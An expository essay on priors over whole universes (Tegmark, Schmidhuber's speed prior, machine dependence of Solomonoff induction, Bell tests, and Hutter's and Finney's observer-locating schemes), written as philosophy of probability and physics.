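Schmidhuber often writes of drawing our universe from a distribution, but he finds a literal draw unsatisfying because it needs true randomness, which has no short explanation. His alternative is to run every program and add up the weights of those that compute a given history. Tegmark holds that all mathematical structures are real, and takes a probability of 50 percent to mean that half the observers see the outcome. He also wonders whether a simulated universe that is already in the ensemble exists "more" if someone runs it. He thinks a memory stick holding a complete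 description of the universe would serve as well as a running computer, and that it would be absurd if the universe's reality depended on whether the stick existed.

Suppose worlds A and B both fit the data so far, with weights 3/4 and 1/4, and the next bit is 1 in A and 0 in B. If the weights are degrees of belief, the probability of a 1 is 3/4. If they are amounts of existence, getting the same answer requires a further assumption, that an observer should expect to be in a world in proportion to how much it exists. If the observer then sees a 1, their degree of belief in B falls to zero, but B's amount of existence stays at 1/4, and the observer has learned only that they are not in B.

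Some objections apply only when a prior measures how much each universe exists. In *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories*, Page argues that contradictory structures can't coexist, and that if many universes exist, together they form one larger structure that is the whole of reality. Tegmark answers that a structure contains no assertions, so a structure with spacetime doesn't contradict one without it. He adds that one can combine any finite number of structures into a structure with unrelated parts. This dispute doesn't matter when a prior measures degrees of belief, because rival hypotheses normally contradict each other.

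Treating the weights as amounts of existence offers an answer to why our equations hold, which is that all the others hold somewhere too. But it also requires a preferred way of encoding worlds as bits, and Tegmark knows of no obvious candidate. Two people who measure description length on different machines can have different degrees of belief without either being mistaken, and shared evidence will usually bring their predictions together. However, at most one of them can be right about how much each world exists.

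## How the weights depend on the description language

A world's weight depends on the choice of reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs, because a world with a short program on one machine can have a long one on another. Defenders of the universal prior usually answer that this choice changes the weights by at most a constant factor, which is a good answer for predictions but a much weaker one for worlds, because some worlds differ only in places that no observer can see.

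### The invariance theorem

Take two universal machines, U and V. Since U can imitate any machine, some string t makes U behave like V from then on, so that U produces from t followed by p whatever V produces from p alone. Let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then t followed by p is a program for x on U, though perhaps not the shortest one, and

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length(t)

The string t acts as a translator, and its length doesn't depend on x. Another translator works in the opposite direction, so the two description lengths of any object differ by at most the length of the longer translator.

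Suppose each translator is 300 bits long. Worlds A and B have description lengths of 1,000 and 1,100 bits on U, so the odds are 2^100 (about 10^30) to 1 in favour of A. Under the theorem, A's description length on V could be as high as 1,300 bits and B's as low as 800. The odds on V would then be 2^500 (about 10^150) to 1 in favour of B.

Translators can be much longer than this, and their lengths can differ greatly between the two directions. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a natural-looking machine and a string of a million coin tosses, which has a weight of about 2^-1,000,000 on that machine. He then defines an artificial machine that prints the string if its input is 0, and runs the rest of the input as the natural machine would if the input starts with 1. The artificial machine is also universal, and it gives the string a weight of more than 1/2. It needs only one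 extra bit to imitate the natural machine, but the natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

Sterkenburg (2018) points out in *Universal Prediction* that if two people fix their machines and then study longer and longer strings, the theorem's constant becomes negligible compared with the description lengths. But if they fix the string first, their choice of machines can make the difference between its description lengths as large as they like. The constant therefore matters less and less for a reasoner's data, which form a growing string, but the choice of machines can still make an arbitrarily large difference for a candidate world, because it is a single object that doesn't grow.

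### Why data cannot always correct the choice

Log loss is a common score for predictions. A predictor that gave probability q to what happened loses −log2(q) bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,000. With a 300-bit translator, every program for V becomes a program for U that is 300 bits longer. The prior on U therefore gives any data at least 2^-300 times the probability that the prior on V gives them, so the predictor using U loses at most 300 bits more in total than the one using V, however long the data run. Over a million observations, that averages at most 0.0003 bits per observation. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) gives a general version, in which a weighted average of predictors loses at most −log2(w) bits more than a member with starting weight w.

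Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another, and an infinite sequence, for which the two predictors never come to agree. If the data come from a computable probability distribution, however, such sequences have probability zero.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two worlds by the ratio of their likelihoods. If everything the reasoner will ever see has the same probability in both worlds, that ratio is always 1 and the odds never change.

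For example, suppose two worlds are grids of cells, each with a left half and a right half that never influence each other. The left half contains the reasoner and is identical in both worlds. In the empty world, every cell on the right is always 0. In the filled world, the cells on the right blink on and off, and that half contains no observers. On machine U, any cell that the program doesn't mention stays at 0. Machine V is the same except that unmentioned cells blink. Overriding the default takes 20 bits on either machine.

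| Machine | Empty world | Filled world | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1,000 bits | 1,020 bits | about a million to 1 for the empty world |
| V | 1,020 bits | 1,000 bits | about a million to 1 for the filled world |

After a trillion observations, the odds are the same as at the start. Two reasoners with identical data can agree about everything they will ever see, but one is almost certain that the right half is empty and the other that it is full. Our universe probably has regions like this, because its expansion is accelerating, so light that very distant galaxies emit today will never reach us.

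This disagreement doesn't arise with a prior over data streams, because both grids produce the same data and so count as the same hypothesis. It makes no difference to someone who cares only about predicting their own observations. But it matters to someone who cares what happens in the right half, or who wanted a prior over worlds to form beliefs about the parts they can't see.

### The search for a natural machine

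Some machines seem more natural than others, and Müller tried to make this precise using the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, as in the example with a million coin tosses. After a universal machine reads a bit, it may behave like a different machine from then on. The artificial machine, for instance, turns into the natural one after reading a 1. Müller defines a random walk over the universal machines in which each step feeds in a random bit, excluding any bit that would lead to a non-universal machine. If the walk spent a stable fraction of its time at each machine, those fractions would form a stationary distribution, and one could use them as weights to average the universal prior over all machines.

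Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. His proof constructs an endless series of universal machines, M1, M2, M3, .... Machine Mi reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into a fixed ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at M1, 3/4 at M2 and 7/8 at M3, and the product of all these chances is about 0.29. A walk that reaches M1 therefore has at least about a 29 percent chance of never returning to it, and in the long run the probability of finding the walk at any particular machine falls to zero. Müller compares the series to a computer virus that keeps producing slightly modified copies of itself.

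The walk does settle on some smaller, still infinite, sets of machines. But if we relabel the outputs of all the machines in such a set, we get another set on which it settles, with the probabilities attached to different strings. In Müller's example, one person encodes the state of a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first, and another lists the velocities first. A simple program converts between the two encodings, but the same state can have different description lengths in each. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove machine dependence must fail. This argument is informal, unlike the result about the random walk, and someone with an independent reason to prefer one encoding could reject it. It still applies directly to worlds, which don't come with an encoding.

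Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the weights of the hypotheses directly. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) prove in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the two ways of writing the universal prior, as a sum over programs and as a weighted average of hypotheses, give exactly the same set of priors. For any positive weights that sum to at most 1 and that a computer can approximate from below, some universal machine produces a prior with exactly those weights. For example, a machine can give a hypothesis an extra weight of 1/4 by reserving all inputs that start with 01 for it.

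The non-equivalence result concerns a wider class of priors, all those that are universal in the sense that they never fall below a fixed fraction of any rival. Some of these priors don't come from any universal machine. One example gives the first bit a probability of exactly 1/2 of being 0 and 1/2 of being 1. A universal machine can't produce this prior because some of its programs never print anything, so its probabilities for the first bit add up to less than 1. Such priors still converge to the truth, because convergence requires only that they stay above the fixed fraction.

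### Priors that mislead an agent

The choice of machine can do more harm when a reasoner also acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, which chooses its actions to maximise expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then build a universal prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε/2. If ε is 0.01, the agent believes with 99 percent probability that departing from the policy means zero reward forever. It will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1.

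The agent never discovers that the threat is empty, because the two environments look identical as long as it obeys. In one example, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. It sticks to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right.

In a second construction, the agent cares only about its first m steps. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before they reach the environment. On average, the actions then don't affect what the agent expects to see, so every policy looks equally good.

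These results are about agents that act, and they don't contradict the good results for prediction. The agent's predictions about the course it follows still converge to the truth. An agent that cares only about its next reward also succeeds at predicting sequences, since later punishments can't deter it. Leike and Hutter say that the machines in both constructions should count as unnatural. But the obedient agent is in a similar position to the reasoner in the grid, because it has only its prior to choose between hypotheses that agree on everything it will see. The agent could find out which is true by disobeying once, whereas no experiment in the left half of the grid can reveal anything about the right half.

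### What the preference for simplicity rests on

One might still choose the simpler of the empty and the filled world, on the grounds that simplicity is a good guide to truth. Sterkenburg examines an argument for that claim. Universal predictors favour data with short descriptions and converge to the truth in essentially every case, so preferring simplicity seems to lead to the truth.

His objection uses the equivalence between machines and weights. The universal predictors are exactly the weighted averages over all effective sources of data, meaning those whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. The apparent preference for simplicity is therefore an assumption that the source is effective. The convergence theorem requires the same assumption, so the argument shows only that predictors built on that assumption do well when it is true.

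The connection between short programs and high weights also depends on how one writes the prior. A program of n bits has weight 2^-n because each bit of input comes from a fair coin flip. Sterkenburg shows that a biased coin can generate the same set of priors if one changes the machines to match. If the coin gives 1 with probability 3/4, the two-bit program 11 has weight 9/16, which is more than the 1/4 for the one-bit program 0.

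In his 2026 preprint, Sterkenburg extends the criticism to the advice that practical methods should approximate the universal prior. Any computable predictor approximates it on some machine, so the advice excludes very little. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defences don't work together. Defenders appeal to long-run convergence to answer the worry about machine dependence, and to computable approximations to answer the worry about uncomputability, but no computable approximation has the universal prior's long-run behaviour.

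The convergence theorems don't support simplicity as a guide, though it may still be a good one. This matters fairly little for predictors, because the theorems still justify using them. But convergence is irrelevant to the right half of the grid, so a preference for simple worlds there needs some other justification.

### Short machines, physical languages and subjectivity

One reply is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. This excludes Müller's artificial machine, which needs a translator of about a million bits. Leike and Hutter object that this rule only replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of a standard machine. The limit on translator length would also have to be very strict, since translators of about 20 bits were enough to reverse the odds between the two grids.

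Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the machine matters mainly when there is little data, and that a reasoner can reduce its influence by supplying background knowledge as an extra input. This works well for prediction. In the grid, however, all the background knowledge comes from the left half. It can shorten the part of the description that the two worlds share, but the machine still determines what happens in unmentioned cells.

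Another option is a language that resembles physics, with fields, symmetries and local laws built in. Kolmogorov hoped that the reasonable languages would differ little from one another, and a physical language would probably rule out many contrived worlds. But physicists developed these concepts to describe the region they can observe. A language in which matter has the same density everywhere by default favours the filled world, and one in which space is empty by default favours the empty world. Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for a most natural machine is really an argument for a particular bias. (The choice of language also affects how many bits it takes to locate an observer, and how simple a mapping from physical states to a computation looks.)

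Solomonoff long considered machine dependence "a serious flaw in the concept", but by 2009 he had accepted the choice of machine as a subjective but necessary way to bring in prior information. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who allowed reasonable people to use different inductive methods. The methods in Carnap's family eventually make the same predictions on any sequence, so the disagreement fades with experience. If priors over worlds are subjective, however, two reasonable people can disagree forever about a region neither can observe. Many Bayesians would be comfortable with that, but it gives up the hope that a universal prior would settle such questions objectively.

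## Weighting universes by the time they take to compute

The universal prior weights a program only by its length, so a program that needs 10^1000 steps to print a history gets the same weight as one of equal length that needs a thousand. Ignoring running time also makes the prior impossible to compute exactly, because some short program may still be running, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it will ever print the history. Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior, which penalizes running time, to fix both problems.

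### FAST and the weights it gives

Under the interleaving scheme for running every program, a 20-bit program that happens to be millionth on the list gets only one step in 2^1,000,000. Schmidhuber's algorithm FAST shares out the steps by length instead. It works in phases, and in phase i every program of n bits, for n up to i, runs for 2^(i−n) steps:

- phase 1: 1-bit programs run for 1 step
- phase 2: 1-bit programs run for 2 steps and 2-bit programs for 1
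- phase 3: 1-bit programs run for 4 steps, 2-bit programs for 2 and 3-bit programs for 1

Each phase repeats the previous phase's work and runs every program for twice as many steps. The weights of prefix-free programs sum to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and the 20-bit program gets at least one step in about a million.

A program of n bits that needs t steps first finishes in the phase where 2^(i−n) reaches t, which is phase n + log2(t), rounded up. Since each phase takes about twice as long as the last, we can give it half the weight, so that phase i has weight 2^-i. The program's weight is then roughly

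2^-(n + log2(t)) = 2^-n / t

Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

Schmidhuber's own definition is slightly different. For each phase i, he adds up the ordinary 2^-n weights of the programs that print the history in that phase, then multiplies the sum by 2^-i. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that length then counts twice, so the weight becomes about 2^-2n / t. The reason is easier to see in an equivalent procedure that draws a time budget at random, with each doubling half as likely, then flips a coin for every bit the program requests and halves the budget each time. To finish an n-bit program that runs for t steps, the procedure must flip the right n bits, which has probability 2^-n, and must have started with a budget of about 2^n × t steps, which has probability of about 2^-n / t.

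Filan and colleagues propose a simpler variant, 2^-n / t, and the choice between the two formulas can change which universe gets more weight. Suppose program A has 1,000 bits and takes 2^100 steps to compute its universe, while program B has 1,040 bits and takes 2^30 steps.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior, 2^-n | 2^-1000 | 2^-1040 | about a trillion to 1 for A |
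| Variant, 2^-n / t | 2^-1100 | 2^-1070 | about a billion to 1 for B |
| Original speed prior, 2^-2n / t | 2^-2100 | 2^-2110 | about a thousand to 1 for A |

If B were only 20 bits longer than A, it would win under both speed priors.

Schmidhuber bases his prior on the postulate that the universes the fastest method can't compute within time t should together have a prior probability inversely proportional to t. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, relaxes this to "at most" inversely proportional. The variant satisfies the relaxed version because every program for such a universe takes more than t steps, so its weight is below 2^-n / t, and the 2^-n terms sum to at most 1. Universes that need more than a million steps therefore share at most a millionth of the total. Schmidhuber motivates the postulate by supposing that the programmer who runs all universes has large but limited resources,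 and so would use the most efficient method and be less likely to run a computation the more resources it needed.

### Predictions about our universe

A program that computes a short history can also compute its continuation, but this takes longer, so the longer history gets less weight. If every moment takes about the same time to compute, the probability that our universe will last 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^-n. With n = 10, it has less than one chance in a thousand of lasting another 14 trillion years, and an infinite future has probability zero. These low probabilities come entirely from the extra computing time, and the universe's laws need not make it end. Schmidhuber allows an exception if the early universe was much harder to compute than later stages, and he grants that nobody can verify the prediction.

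He also predicts that all apparent randomness in physics is pseudorandom, meaning that a short, fast program produces it. The decays of widely separated neutrons would then follow a common hidden pattern, and so would measurements on entangled particles. He suggests that physicists may not have found the pattern because they haven't looked for it systematically.

This prediction depends on counting program length twice. A history with N truly random bits needs about N extra bits of program, which multiplies its weight by 2^-2N under the original prior. There are 2^N such histories, so together they keep a fraction 2^-N of the weight, or about 10^-30 for 100 random bits. Under the variant, each history's weight falls only by a factor of 2^N, which the number of histories offsets, so only running time still reduces their combined weight. The variant therefore easily allows for real chance,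 unless one assumes from the start, as Schmidhuber does in 2003, that the universe is deterministic.

Pseudorandomness is hard to test for. The second billion binary digits of π look random although a short program prints them, so a failure to find a pattern in decay data would not refute the prediction. Schmidhuber calls it verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within any time fixed in advance. He also predicts that large quantum computers will not work well, because they would need exponentially growing resources. This second prediction is much easier to test. Aaronson argues in *Quanta of Solace* that progress in building these machines has put the burden on those who think they can't be scaled up.

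### What Bell tests leave open

Experiments on entangled particles also limit how a program could produce quantum outcomes. In a common form of Bell test, two particles fly to distant detectors. Each detector has a setting of 0 or 1 and records an outcome of 0 or 1. The pair scores a point if the outcomes agree, unless both settings are 1, in which case it scores if they differ. If each particle carries fixed instructions for both settings, the pair must fail for at least one of the four combinations of settings, so its average score with random settings can't exceed 75 percent. Quantum mechanics allows about 85 percent. In 2015, three groups each closed the main experimental loopholes in a single experiment, and their results still exceeded limits of this kind.

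These results exclude a separate pseudorandom generator inside each particle if the detector settings are independent of the particles, but they allow a program that computes the universe as a whole and lets the setting at one detector affect the outcome at the other. Schmidhuber expected nonlocal regularities of this sort, so the results don't contradict him.

Bell tests don't exclude superdeterminism, in which the measurement settings and the particles' properties are correlated because the same past determines both. *Requirements for a loophole-free photonic Bell test using imperfect setting generators* (2014) points out that closing the locality loophole already requires assuming that the settings don't depend on earlier conditions. Experimenters have taken settings from the light of distant quasars and from 100,000 people playing a video game. *Rethinking Superdeterminism* (2019) argues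 that this doesn't help, because a superdeterministic universe would determine the quasars and the players too. But a deterministic program doesn't automatically produce the right correlations, and *The Last Loophole in Bell's Theorem?* (2024) notes that supporters of superdeterminism still need a theory that reproduces all the confirmed predictions of quantum mechanics.

A nonlocal program has a different difficulty, which is to keep its influence hidden, since nobody has managed to send a message faster than light. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, describe how two experimenters, Alice and Bob, could exploit such a program if they knew any upper limit on its running time:

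1. In some rounds, both use settings they agreed on beforehand. Bob goes through all programs within the time limit and picks the first that fits every outcome he has seen in these rounds. After finitely many mistakes, he settles on one that predicts correctly from then on.
2. In the other rounds, Alice uses the bits of a message as her settings. Bob chooses a setting for which his outcome depends on hers, and reads off the bit.

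The rounds must alternate in a pattern that the hidden program is too slow to predict. Otherwise, the program could behave differently in each. A speed prior favours fast pseudorandom generators, so the generators it favours are the easiest to exploit. The result isn't an experimental refutation, because Bob can't tell when he has found the right program and the search has no known time limit. A program for the whole universe also computes Alice and Bob, including their pattern of rounds, so it could in principle use that pattern to keep the signal from appearing.

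### Loss bounds and the cost of prediction

Speed priors can also serve to predict data. Filan and colleagues consider data from a source whose probabilities can be worked out, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the data. Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the total expected loss of a predictor that knows the source. They prove that a predictor using the variant 2^-n / t loses at most this much more:

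2D + 2√(L × D)

Here D grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of observations, whereas for the universal prior it stays below a constant. If the source is deterministic and correct predictions incur no loss, L is zero and the bound reduces to 2D. Increasing the number of observations from a thousand to a million then roughly doubles the bound on the number of errors.

The original speed prior also makes only logarithmically many errors on deterministic sequences of this kind. For sources that involve chance, the same proof gives no useful bound, again because the prior penalizes program length twice. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable result holds for these sources.

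Both priors are computable, but neither is practical. In the worst case, the time needed to approximate the original prior grows exponentially with the length of the data, and the known method for the variant takes doubly exponential time. No polynomial-time method can approximate either prior arbitrarily closely. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence by always choosing the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. That sequence would take only polynomial time to compute, so predictions based on the method should contain few errors, yet every one would be wrong.

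On data that a polynomial-time program generates, the original speed prior takes only polynomial time to compute. The variant has better guarantees for chance events, but the method found so far for computing it still takes exponential time on this data.

### Running time on different machines

Changing the reference machine adds at most a constant number of bits to a program, but it can slow the program down by a factor that grows with its running time. For example, a Turing machine with one tape may need about t² steps for a computation that takes t steps on several tapes. Suppose that world A's program is 15 bits shorter than world B's but takes 2^100 steps instead of 2^90. If each program's weight is divided by its running time, A outweighs B by a factor of 2^5 on the faster machine. If moving to one tape squares both running times, A becomes slower than B by a factor of 2^20, and B outweighs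 A by 2^5.

Schmidhuber replies that we can still predict well if the universe runs on a different machine from ours, because the speed prior defined on our machine stays above a fixed fraction of the one defined on the other. This is true if the machines' speeds differ by a constant factor. If the slowdown is polynomial, the fraction shrinks as the data grow, but slowly enough that the logarithmic loss bounds still hold. However, good predictions don't determine the relative probabilities of worlds that look the same to the reasoner, which is also a problem for priors based on program length.

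### The cost of quantum worlds

Quantum mechanics makes the time penalty far more severe. Writing out the general state of 300 entangled spins takes 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No known classical method avoids this growth in general. If our universe really follows quantum mechanics, its laws may be short, but a classical program for its history would take so long to run that the speed prior would give it almost no weight.

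Schmidhuber accepts the implication and predicts that large quantum computations will fail. Alternatively, some undiscovered method might let a classical computer do quantum computations efficiently. *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* discusses whether quantum phenomena are evidence that such a method exists. Most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

One could also measure running time on a quantum computer. Lloyd (2013), in *The Universe as Quantum Computer*, argues that the universe can be regarded as one, and quantum physics would be fast to compute on such a machine. The essay *a computational complexity argument for many worlds* objects that a prior isn't supposed to depend on observations, and people had no reason to adopt this machine until they had observed quantum effects. They also found classical computation simpler, despite living in a quantum world.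 The essay favors keeping the classical machine and counting observers per step of computation, so that the count for a program that computes every branch of the quantum state includes the observers in all of them. This changes the speed prior into a rule about observers, and it requires a theory in which the other branches contain observers.

### Whether a world has a budget

A more basic objection is that physical worlds may not run on a computer. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak distinguish the engineer Konrad Zuse's thesis that the universe is a computer from the logician Robin Gandy's thesis that every discrete deterministic physical assembly is computable. A planet's orbit can be computable without anything computing it. Only something like Zuse's thesis gives running time a physical meaning, and even then we know nothing about the computer. One reply in the discussion *Does quantum mechanics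 make simulations negligible?* is that whoever runs our universe may be very patient, or may have something more powerful than a Turing machine.

A reasoner with limited time has good reason to use a speed prior for prediction, because it needs a prior it can compute. But a limit on the reasoner's computing time doesn't imply a limit on the world's. The reasoner's limit also doesn't determine the size of the penalty. Dividing by t² would satisfy the relaxed postulate as well, and would square the disadvantage of every slow world.

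### Cheap partial worlds

A time penalty also favours worlds that contain less. In the example of the grid with two halves that never interact, a world with only the left half takes about half as many steps to compute as the full grid, so it gets roughly twice the weight.

Suppose a program computes our solar system in detail and uses a fast approximation for the light from everything else. With very roughly 10^22 stars in the observable universe, this might reduce computing time by a factor of 10^22, or about 2^73. Under the variant, the partial world would outweigh the full one if the approximation took fewer than 73 extra bits of code, which is about nine typed characters. It would surely take more, since it has to agree with everything astronomers measure. But in a quantum world the savings can be exponential. Leaving out the exact state of 300 entangled spins that nobody measures could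 save a factor of about 2^300, enough to offset 300 extra bits of code, and a universe offers vastly more such savings.

A program that outputs a reasoner's data could go further and skip the simulation. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers the hypothesis that aliens built our Earth as a kind of zoo to manipulate someone's predictions. A speed prior seems to penalise this hypothesis for the large universe around the zoo, but a program that reasons abstractly about what such aliens would do might be both short and fast. A commenter doubts that the program could know what the aliens would show us without simulating them. Requiring every hypothesis to print a complete history would exclude such shortcuts, but it would not exclude small worlds, whose complete histories are quick to compute.

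## The cost of locating the observer in the world

The most direct way to connect a world to a reasoner's data is to add a bridge rule to the world's description and count the bits of both. A hypothesis then loses weight if its observer is hard to find.

### Simple physics or a simple bridge

Bensinger illustrates the choice with an imaginary agent, Cai, which sees a sequence of colours (cyan, yellow and magenta) and tries to predict the next one. Cai believes it is the central tile in a three-by-three grid, where each tile is white, black or grey and changes by fixed rules that depend only on the tiles it shares an edge with. Cai therefore reads its colours in groups of four, as signs of the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

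Under hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. That bridge rule is very short, but the tiles have to follow complicated laws to produce the colours Cai has seen. Under hypothesis B, the laws are simpler but the bridge rule from tiles to colours is more complicated. Both hypotheses fit the sixteen colours seen so far but predict different later ones.

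Suppose the laws take 60 bits in A and 35 in B, and the bridge rule takes 10 bits in A and 30 in B. The totals are 70 and 65, so B starts with odds of 32 to 1. If only the laws count, the odds for B are about 33 million to 1. If Cai distrusts elaborate bridge rules and counts each of their bits twice, the totals are 80 and 95, and A starts with odds of about 33,000 to 1. The physics of tiles doesn't determine how much weight Cai should give a bit of the bridge rule relative to a bit of the laws.

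Penalizing bridge rules too little or too much gives absurd results. Bensinger points out that if the penalty is almost zero, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. If the penalty is too large, the best hypothesis is a world of objects shaped exactly like the reasoner's own mental states. An AI's designers could avoid choosing a penalty by building in one fixed bridge rule, but they don't know for certain how the AI's perceptions arise from physics, and its hardware may change.

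### Hutter's complete theories

Hutter counts a bit of bridge the same as a bit of physics. His "complete theory of everything" is a pair of programs. The world program q generates a universe, and the observer program s takes that universe as input and outputs what one observer in it records. The observer can be a video camera, which avoids having to model a human being. Among the pairs whose output matches all the data so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest

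Length(q) + Length(s)

He applies this to a series of ever larger worlds. To locate the Sun, he lists all the stars that have ever existed, very roughly 3 × 10^22 of them, in order of creation. Specifying a position in that list takes about 75 bits. Picking out one of eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one of seven billion people takes 33.

| World | What the observer program must pick out | Bits |
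|---|---|---|
| A child's world, centred on the child | nothing | 0 |
| Earth at the centre | a person | 33 |
| Sun at the centre | a planet and a person | 36 |
| Modern cosmology | a star, a planet and a person | 111 |
| All computable universes | also the program for our universe | the length of an ordinary physical theory |
| Champernowne's number | our universe's whole history | the length of that history |

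The totals cancel the advantage of the last two worlds' short programs. The other moves add little length. Putting the Sun at the centre took 3 more bits and some code to convert the planets' orbits into the view from Earth, so the new model was better if its world program was shorter by more than this added length. For imperfect models, Hutter also adds the length of a table that corrects their wrong predictions, which counts further against the old astronomy.

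Hutter guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. The 111 bits for finding one person are less than 1 percent of this, but they only encode positions in lists. His count leaves out the instructions the observer program also needs to recognise stars, planets and people in the world program's output, and to read off what one of those people perceives.

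### UDASSA

The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed a similar idea, UDASSA, on an internet mailing list, and another cryptographer, Hal Finney, later summarised it. The name stands for the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. UDASSA applies to observer-moments, which *Summary of UDASSA* defines as stretches of experience too short to contain any perceptible change. Each observer-moment x has a weight under the universal prior, which is a sum over all the programs that output x. Under the self-selection assumption, a reasoner should expect to be a given observer-moment in proportion to its weight.

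This definition doesn't mention worlds. They come in through a conjecture about which programs contribute most. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, strongly suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that builds a universe and one that selects an observer from it. The second part is a locator. If Finney is right, the sum is approximately

weight(x) ≈ Σ 2^-(length(W) + length(L))

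where the sum runs over pairs in which the locator L, applied to the world that W builds, outputs x. Hutter's rule picks the shortest pair for a growing record of data, whereas UDASSA adds up all the pairs for a single moment.

Finney's reason is that a program that simply contained the observer-moment would be much longer. For example, suppose the moment takes 8 million bits to write out, about as much as a one-megabyte photograph, and a world and its locator together take 30,000. The two-part program then has 2^7,970,000 times as much weight. If part of the moment is random noise, both programs must include it, which reduces the ratio. A program could also compress the moment in other ways, without generating a world. Nobody has shown that the two-part programs have more weight than these alternatives, though it is a reasonable guess.

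In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney gives an older version of the formula, based on a proposal of Dai's, in which a universe contributes its weight multiplied by the fraction of its resources that the observer-moment takes up. This follows from the sum if locators are plain addresses. In a world of N cells, each address takes log2(N) bits and so has weight 1/N. If the observer-moment occupies n cells and a locator can find it from any of them, those n addresses together contribute n/N.

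### How long a locator might be

If the observer is Hutter's video camera and the world program outputs a classical record of every field at every point, locating one pixel in space and time takes about 410 bits. The observable universe is about 9 × 10^26 metres across, so each of the three spatial coordinates takes about 110 bits to specify to within a micrometre. Specifying a moment to within a microsecond in 14 billion years takes about 79 bits. If the whole universe is much larger than the part we can observe, each doubling of its width adds 3 bits.

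The locator must then follow the camera as the Earth moves, find the other pixels, and convert electric charge into numbers at the right rate. A few thousand bits might be enough. On these assumptions, the locator takes fewer bits than Hutter's 16,000 for the laws, though not by a large factor, and most of the total comes from the part that is hardest to estimate. Locating a human observer would presumably take more bits, since the locator would have to translate neural activity.

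Quantum mechanics could add far more bits to an observer's address. In the many-worlds interpretation, the universe splits into branches whenever a quantum event has several possible outcomes. After N events with two equally likely outcomes there are 2^N branches, so an address for one branch takes N bits. Finney concludes that such a universe contributes almost nothing to any observer's weight, which would mean that a theory of many universes counts against the many-worlds interpretation.

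Adding up the locators' weights weakens this objection. If the observer-moment depends on only k of the N events, it occurs in 2^(N−k) branches, each with weight 2^−N, for a total weight of 2^−k. A single world with true randomness has the same remaining penalty, because its description must also specify the k outcomes. As Finney recognises, a single world gains an advantage only if a short pseudorandom program produces all its chance events.

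### The return of the observation channel

These constructions assign weights to pairs of a world and an observer program, which serves as an observation channel. After data come in, a world's weight therefore depends on how easily a program can extract those data from it. That dependence may be acceptable, but the weighting rule also doesn't specify what belongs to the world and what belongs to the channel.

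Any pair (q, s) of a world program and an observer program can be replaced by another that makes exactly the same predictions. The new world program runs q, applies s to the result, and outputs only the observer's data, which the new observer program copies. The new pair is longer by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the reference machine, but its "world" contains only one observer's data. Hutter suggests that a non-trivial world program in the best pair might be evidence for an objective reality. The new world program is also non-trivial, because it computes a whole universe to produce its output. Treating that universe as part of the world or as only a step in a calculation changes the total program length by perhaps a few dozen bits, and no observation can reveal which description is right.

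One could require the world program to output a complete physical history, but would then have to define "physical" and "complete". Finney avoids this question by assuming that everything that exists, including universes and observers, is an information pattern. This assumption is consistent, but it gives physical worlds no special status.

Under Finney's principle, you are more likely to be a pattern with a high weight. He admits this seems to suggest that you might be a table or the number 3, and therefore compares only patterns whose nature and complexity are similar to ours. The universal prior doesn't define that class, so someone still has to decide what counts as an observer.

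### Observers in easily described places

Suppose one observer lives near each of the 3 × 10^22 stars in Hutter's list, and all of them have identical bodies and experiences. With equal weights, each would have a share of 1 in 3 × 10^22. But a program can specify "the first star" without the 75-bit number needed to pick out a typical star. If specifying the first star takes 10 bits, the observer there gets about a thousandth of the total weight, some 3 × 10^19 times an equal share.

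The size of an observer matters too. If a locator is an address in space, a mind with a thousandth of the volume takes about 10 more bits to find. Finney accepts this and predicts that if people learn to miniaturise minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves among the small ones, unless there are many more of them. (Whether large numbers of observers should raise a world's weight is a separate dispute.)

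Some such inequality is unavoidable in a world with infinitely many observers, but it is harder to justify when there are finitely many. Our own unremarkable position isn't strong evidence against it, because in the example the observers near all the other stars together still have about 99.9 percent of the weight.

Finney also predicts that the universe should not be much bigger than it must be for humans to exist, since humans are harder to find in a larger one. This prediction is weak because a universe ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume, which adds only about 10 bits to an address. A program for a smaller universe would lose that advantage if it needed more than 10 extra bits to set the size.

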